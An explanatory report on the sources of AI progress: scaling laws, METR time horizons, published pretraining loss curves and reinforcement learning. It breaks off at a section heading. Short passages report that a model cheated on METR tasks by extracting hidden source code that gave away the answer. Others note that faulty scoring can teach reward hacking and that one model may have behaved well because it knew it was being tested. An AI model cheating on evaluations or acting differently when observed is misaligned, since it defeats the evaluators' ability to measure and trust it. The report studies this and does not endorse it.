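# Will the next phase of AI progress come from better models or wider use? Forecasts, track records and disagreements

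## What could drive the next gains in AI?

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) is based largely on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then write, reason, produce code and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release stronger models every few months, while businesses and households are still working out what to do with the earlier ones. If AI does far more of the world's work in two years than it does today, the cause could be more capable models, or it could be better ways of using models much like the present ones, such as connecting them to tools, building them into products and rearranging work around them. Forecasters disagree about which will contribute more. The answer matters to an insurer, for example, that is deciding whether to reorganise its claims department around existing models now or wait for the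 next release.

### From a training run to a workplace

Several stages of work lie between a model and its effect on the economy, and an improvement at any of them can look like "better AI" from the outside. For example, when a pipe bursts in a flat, the owner sends the insurer a claim form, photographs and a plumber's invoice. Someone at the insurer then has to decide whether the policy covers the damage, how much to pay, and whether anything about the claim looks wrong.

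Developers begin with pretraining, the broadest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. The result is a base model. Developers usually evaluate it by its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would score log 2, about 0.69. With a better base model, the claims system would misread the plumber's invoice less often and would know more about an unusual pipe material or a rarely used policy clause. However, a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed increase in correctly settled claims.

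Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Part of it teaches the model to follow instructions, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer could have the model decide thousands of closed insurance claims and reward the decisions that match those of experienced adjusters. The model might then learn to ask for a missing receipt instead of guessing. Reinforcement learning needs a usable score. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology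 Review. An insurer can check a payout against the repair bill within weeks, but it may take years to find out whether a harsh refusal drove away a good customer.

After training, the operator can still choose how much computation the model spends on each answer, which is called inference compute. With a small amount, a model assessing an insurance claim reads it and replies. If the operator allows more, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, compares two clauses that seem to conflict and recalculates the depreciation on the floorboards. This costs more, but the same model makes a better decision.

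A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. For an insurance claim, the scaffold would let the model open the policy database, look up local repair prices, search for earlier claims from the same address, and try again when a photograph fails to load. Without access to the policy, even a strong model would have to guess what it covers.

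Then someone has to turn the agent into a product that the insurer's staff can work with. It needs permissions, a record of each decision for the auditors, a link to the payment system, and a screen that shows claims handlers why the agent proposes €2,400 and not €3,100. These additions don't make the model more capable, but an insurer could hardly use the agent without them.

Adoption by people and firms comes last. An insurer that buys the product but still has a supervisor check every claim from scratch saves very little. It gains more when it lets the agent settle small claims alone, moves its handlers to the disputed ones and teaches them to recognise the agent's typical mistakes. Economists use the term diffusion for the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful. A related term, capability overhang, is the gap between what AI systems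 can do and what people and organisations get from them. Even if developers stopped training new models, better scaffolds, products and working practices could narrow that gap, though nobody knows by how much.

### Why capability and application overlap

This chain does not divide cleanly into "raw capability" and "application". Inference compute fits neither half well, since developers train models to use long reasoning and customers then decide how much of it to buy. Scaffolds are a bigger problem for the division because they affect the test scores that people cite as evidence of raw capability.

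Much of that evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems by combining each model with a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff try the combination on a small set of development tasks, choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Claude Code and Codex, and fix spurious failures before the main test. A higher score may therefore come from a better model, a better scaffold, or a better match between them. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts, as well as the model's own tendencies, can influence how often a model cheats, which can affect its score. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured result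 depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

Wider use also helps make models better. Customers' payments help fund larger training runs, and developers learn from customers' complaints where agents fail.

One can still ask how much more today's models would yield with better tools and workplaces, or how much more a better model would yield with today's tools and workplaces. The two amounts need not sum to the total gain, since a better model and a reorganised claims department can be worth far more together than either would be alone. Some of the disagreement over which source matters more is about how to divide the credit for this joint gain.

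### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the score no longer separates them. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single index, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Such an index ranks models well enough, but a point on it has no everyday meaning.

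METR's alternative is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Writing a data-conversion script takes 56 minutes, and writing custom code to speed up a trading simulation takes eight hours.

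METR first hires professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no valid human time, it uses a value supplied by an expert. This applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR adopted in January 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

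Agents then attempt every task several times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β come from the fit for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives h divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon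 of two hours. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be roughly 20 minutes, although Kwa and colleagues thought they had too little data to measure success rates that high. An insurer would care most about these higher rates, because an agent that fails on half its claims saves little checking.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it keeps running. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks, so an agent that clears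 an insurer's backlog of a thousand simple claims has not shown a long horizon.

The human times also come from people who are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

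The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

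### The latest values

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) obtained almost the same figure, 196.5 days, with the enlarged suite. Progress seems to have sped up more recently. Epoch AI dates a clear acceleration on several measures to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. But it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

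By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those are guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was still within the reliable range at 3 hours 6 minutes, about double the April record of 1.5 hours. That figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate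 predictions in forecasting tournaments).

| Model | Year | Success rate | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 50% | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 50% | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | 50% | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 50% | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 50% | about 12 hours | Cotra |
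| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | Forecasting Research Institute |

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

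The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

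A more serious doubt is whether horizons on tidy, checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index, not from METR tests of the same models, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Still, the conversion alone would be hard-pressed to explain such a large gap, which fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

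### Where AI stands in December 2026

Claims about AI from even a year ago need checking against current models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index. METR (2026) judged another new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America adds, however, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders of its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

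## Do larger and better-trained base models still bring gains?

Every later stage in building an AI system starts from a base model, so if pretraining stopped improving, gains from the later stages would eventually shrink. In late 2024 many people in the field thought pretraining was stalling. In November 2026, twelve days after a Stanford panel announced that scaling was reaching its limits, OpenAI published measurements indicating that its base models were improving quickly again. Whether the two claims conflict depends on how much improvement a developer should expect from a larger training run.

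### What a scaling law predicts

Before a company commits a year of computing time to one large model, it trains a series of small ones, plots their loss and extrapolates. A scaling law is the formula behind that extrapolation. According to the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, loss depends very smoothly on the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the original formulation in 2020. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted another version to several hundred training runs, then tested it by training a model called Chinchilla:

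L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. DeepMind's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Other researchers later refitted the formula to the same runs and got somewhat different constants, so the proportions in the example below are more reliable than the last decimals.

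A training run takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Making both ten times larger would take a hundred times the computation, and doing the same again would take another hundredfold increase.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss (L) |
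|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

Going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.123, and going from there to 7 trillion lowers it by another 0.061. Each hundredfold increase in computation removes about half of the remaining gap between the model's loss and E. The gains on this curve shrink steadily but never reach zero.

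The amount of training text matters as much as the model's size. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, worse than the 700-billion-parameter model in the table. A model with a slightly higher loss can also be the better one to build if it takes less computation to run. If a developer spent Chinchilla's training computation on 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the loss would be 1.96 rather than 1.94, but each answer would take roughly a tenth as much computation. Developers do make this trade. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for their size, the same ratio as in this example.

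### Compute, text and algorithms

More computation raises N and D but does not change the constants in the formula. Better text or a better algorithm in effect changes the constants, so the same computation produces a lower loss. The difference matters to forecasters because every training run needs chips and electricity, while a company that finds a better way to filter web pages can reuse it in the next run at little extra cost.

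Patel and Han tried to measure how much of past progress came from better text and how much from better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for an open model and the best-known public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, six years of better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements hardly interacted. If their effects multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computation than one in 2019 to reach the same score.

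That experiment used about 60,000 times less computation than Chinchilla, and Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large models. A small model can learn less, so careful selection of its training text helps it more. Many algorithmic advances also mattered because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into the available memory. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token, might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tried it only on small runs could easily discard it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training text has mattered a great deal, but weak evidence about how OpenAI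 or Anthropic obtained their latest gains.

### The plateau of 2024

By the end of 2024, the largest companies had gone a year without releasing a model that was both much bigger and dramatically better. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, described a run of smaller models with surprisingly strong performance, such as Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Caputo was concerned that legislators were writing rules on the assumption that more capable AI would come from ever larger pretraining runs.

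OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, against 130 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the gain was probably real. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 142 in December, and its successor o3 reached 147 in April. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were producing larger gains than increased size was, and the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years up to the end of 2025 as in the two years before.

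Those who reported a plateau in 2024 therefore had a point about base models, at least at OpenAI, but AI progress as a whole was not slowing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

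### OpenAI's loss data

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their base models, so until 22 November 2026 outsiders could only guess whether larger and better-trained ones still bring gains. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them all on the same set of its own code, which it had held out of training.

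Pachocki argues that the many techniques of AI development mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression is equivalent to prediction. A program that predicts the next token well can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so better prediction makes a smaller file. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

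On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the perplexities are e^0.99, or 2.69, for GPT-3.5 and e^0.91, or 2.48, for GPT-4. On average, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. Its loss is equivalent to 1.31 bits per token, so a million tokens of the code could be compressed to about 164 kilobytes, compared with 179 for GPT-3.5. These losses are far below those in the table above because code is more predictable than web text, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

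Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the curve stays nearly flat for almost three years. He finds that improvement begins with GPT-5.3, with a very large drop by GPT-6.2 and a further drop for an internal model that OpenAI has not released.

The chart also has labels for what the models can do. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) guesses from these labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same base, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Such labels are easier to add afterwards than in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company could therefore forecast its next model's loss quite well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

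### How sharp was the break in 2026?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to the released models, leaving out the internal one. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the faster rate lower the loss by about 0.12. Starting from around 0.9, that would put GPT-6.2 Astra near 0.8, or a perplexity of about 2.2. At the earlier rate, the same improvement would have taken more than five years. If the faster rate lasted, the loss would reach roughly 0.6 by the end of 2027, though a scaling law gives no reason to expect a straight line to continue for long.

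The factor of seven is the least certain part of this. METR's own range is four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. Only a few of the 13 models came out after February 2026, so each of them strongly affects the steeper line. The gentler line also fits the earlier models poorly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone differ by 0.08, about as much as the line falls over its whole length. OpenAI's base models improved quickly up to GPT-4, barely improved for years, and then improved quickly again.

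Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, have similar scores. If so, OpenAI already had a base model of that quality in February 2025, and part of the later fall in scores only brought its regular models down to a level that a larger model had reached a year earlier.

gw offers an explanation along these lines. It was widely understood, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model with the code name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements together and use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. On this account the steep fall is a catch-up, and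 the average over the whole series is a better guide to the future. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year if GPT-6.2 Astra is indeed near 0.8, which is about twice METR's earlier rate and less than a third of its recent one.

Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped to establish scaling laws in 2020. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test text, so the levels of their curves are not comparable. The shapes of the curves suggest that OpenAI's long plateau was largely its own problem, but also that catching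 up does not explain the whole speed-up, since Anthropic had no such plateau and may have sped up too.

The test set could also mislead because recent models learn from more code than older ones did. A model that has seen more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection, and Raschka, who welcomes the data, mentions the share of code in the training mix as a possible source of future gains. The best check so far is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of 19 reasoning models with public weights. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their base models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, so perplexity on code is probably a fair guide to perplexity on other text.

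Ivanov's check does not cover features specific to OpenAI's codebase. The company admits that the amount of held-out text is small. If OpenAI's models wrote some of that code, or if newer models were trained on other code by the same engineers, the models would predict it more accurately for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have affected the older part of the curve. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss per token about 11% higher, enough to turn 0.91 into 1.01. If uncorrected, such a change would hide real progress around 2024 and make the later break look sharper than it was. It would not produce the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed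 the tokenizer again.

Even if the measurements are perfect, they don't show how much computation went into training each model. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If OpenAI used a hundred times as much computation for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-5.2, it moved along a known curve and will need far more for the next step. If it used about the same amount, it found better training text or better algorithms, and further gains could require little extra computation. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show which happened. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, believes that greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development.

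### What a lower loss is worth

A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 looks small because it is an average per token. Over a function of 100 tokens the differences multiply, and the newer model assigns about 60,000 times as much probability as GPT-4 did to the code the programmer actually wrote. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026 matching the one in the loss, although gains of this size might be expected to show up in tests of ability.

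METR's researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their usual work. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason in steps or correct an earlier mistake. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model stays much the same. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, so that their overall performance improved at a steady pace. Kaplan describes something similar at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but barely changed loss.

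Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much progress comes from better pretraining and how much from everything else. Using the 19 public models, Ivanov predicted a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, and the prediction fits well (R² of 0.90). Among models with equally good base models, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any better pretraining. Roughly the other half came with lower loss. Ivanov is not sure that this carries over to the private models of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is still the most direct estimate available of the gains from better base models, and half is a large share given that many people had dismissed such gains two years earlier.

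### Text, electricity and money

The Stanford panel was more sceptical. Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a group of experts to assess the field. This year's panel of twelve, led by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, published its findings on 10 November. As Constantin (2026) summarises in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel argues that scaling, building AI with ever more compute and data, powered the main advances of the past five years. It says that scaling is now running short of new, high-quality data and that the computation for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

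The scaling law lets us test the claim about cost. The largest run in the table above takes 6 × 10^27 operations. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, draws two kilowatts including cooling, and costs $50,000 including its share of the building. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 700,000 chips, which would cost $35 billion and draw 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest companies could manage that, and they could use the chips for other work afterwards. Another hundredfold increase in computation would take $3.5 trillion and 140 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average electricity use in the United States, and would lower the loss by about 0.03. More efficient chips would reduce the money and power needed, but hardly by a factor of a hundred within a few years.

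Text runs out at about the same point. The run in the table needs 140 trillion tokens, and the next one would need 1.4 quadrillion. Patel and Han think of a frontier model as taking in hundreds of trillions. Developers can filter their text more strictly, but then they must train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They can also have models write new training text. All the large companies do this, and Patel and Han see no particular reason to think it fails, although they did not test it. If it does fail, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall.

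Local opposition may slow data centre construction before physical limits do. In the US elections of November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The AI100 panel says that investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The panel finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If investors came to agree, they could stop funding larger training runs well before electricity ran short.

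The panel's view of brute scaling is therefore well supported, since present efficiency leaves room for perhaps one more hundredfold increase in scale. Base models could still improve, because the smarter algorithms that the panel expects would themselves lower the pretraining loss. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, six years of better text and recipes had the same effect as a 44-fold increase in computation. OpenAI's data, published after the panel had finished, rule out a general halt in base-model improvement in 2026. Whether the loss can keep falling depends mainly on how much of OpenAI's reduction came from additional computation.

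## How much can be added after pretraining?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. The two have almost the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code, 0.904 and 0.902, but their reported capability scores are 127 and 149, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI almost certainly added most of the extra capability after pretraining.

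### What the gap between GPT-4o and o3 means

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The index rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple form, it uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's time horizons:

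s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *s* is a model's expected score on a benchmark, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Any subset of the benchmarks is enough to estimate *C*. Anthropic's version mixes its own benchmarks with external ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method.

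Epoch AI fixes its public scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among models without reasoning. OpenAI gained those 18 points in 11 months, which would have taken about 16 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one.

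Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of o3's improvement over GPT-4o, because o3 also uses much more inference compute. It writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, while GPT-4o answers directly. OpenAI does not disclose which base model each of its models was built on, and two models with equal loss may have different bases. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI turned its base models, including GPT-4o, into reasoning models through reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data.

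Models with public weights allow a cleaner comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, R1 scored 139.7 a month later, and an updated R1 scored 142.0 in May 2025, a gain of almost nine points without a new base model. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Gains of six to nine points equal five to eight months of progress at the recent pace. They are large for a single base model, but only a third to a half of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

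Kaplan uses the OpenAI pair to argue that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a speed limit on AI. The less capable GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876, so a limit on loss would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have the same loss on Anthropic's data, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. If Ivanov's estimate for public models also holds for private ones, a cap on loss alone could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

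### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

OpenAI describes the training of its o-series models only as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The general procedure is well known, however. A developer often starts by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, so that it sets out its steps in a usable form. The developer then collects problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each one a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and a program gives every attempt a score of 1 or 0. In a common version of the method, the training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

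Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt i)

In this sum, r_i is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score of all attempts at the problem, and ∇ log p(attempt i) is the change that would make that attempt more likely. Attempts that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

For example, suppose a model calculates the payout for a flooded kitchen eight times and gets it right twice. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If the correct attempts are the ones in which the model recalculated the depreciation before answering, it will recalculate more often next time, without anyone having to write that habit into the training data. But if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves some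 of the time, and harder ones as it improves. If a weak base model never finds the right answer, the method has nothing to reinforce, which is one reason the gains from pretraining and post-training are hard to separate.

Models also learn less per unit of computation from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model predicts every token of the text and can be right or wrong on each one. In reinforcement learning, it may write ten thousand tokens and receive a single score of 1 or 0 at the end. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

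Training rewards whatever scores well, so a faulty scoring program can also teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them, and a mistake in any one can have this effect. Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, and offers some early evidence that this would be less safe. Anthropic put four models through post-training in the same batch and then audited them for misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better, so the models with stronger bases behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved well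 for that reason.

### Buying accuracy with inference compute

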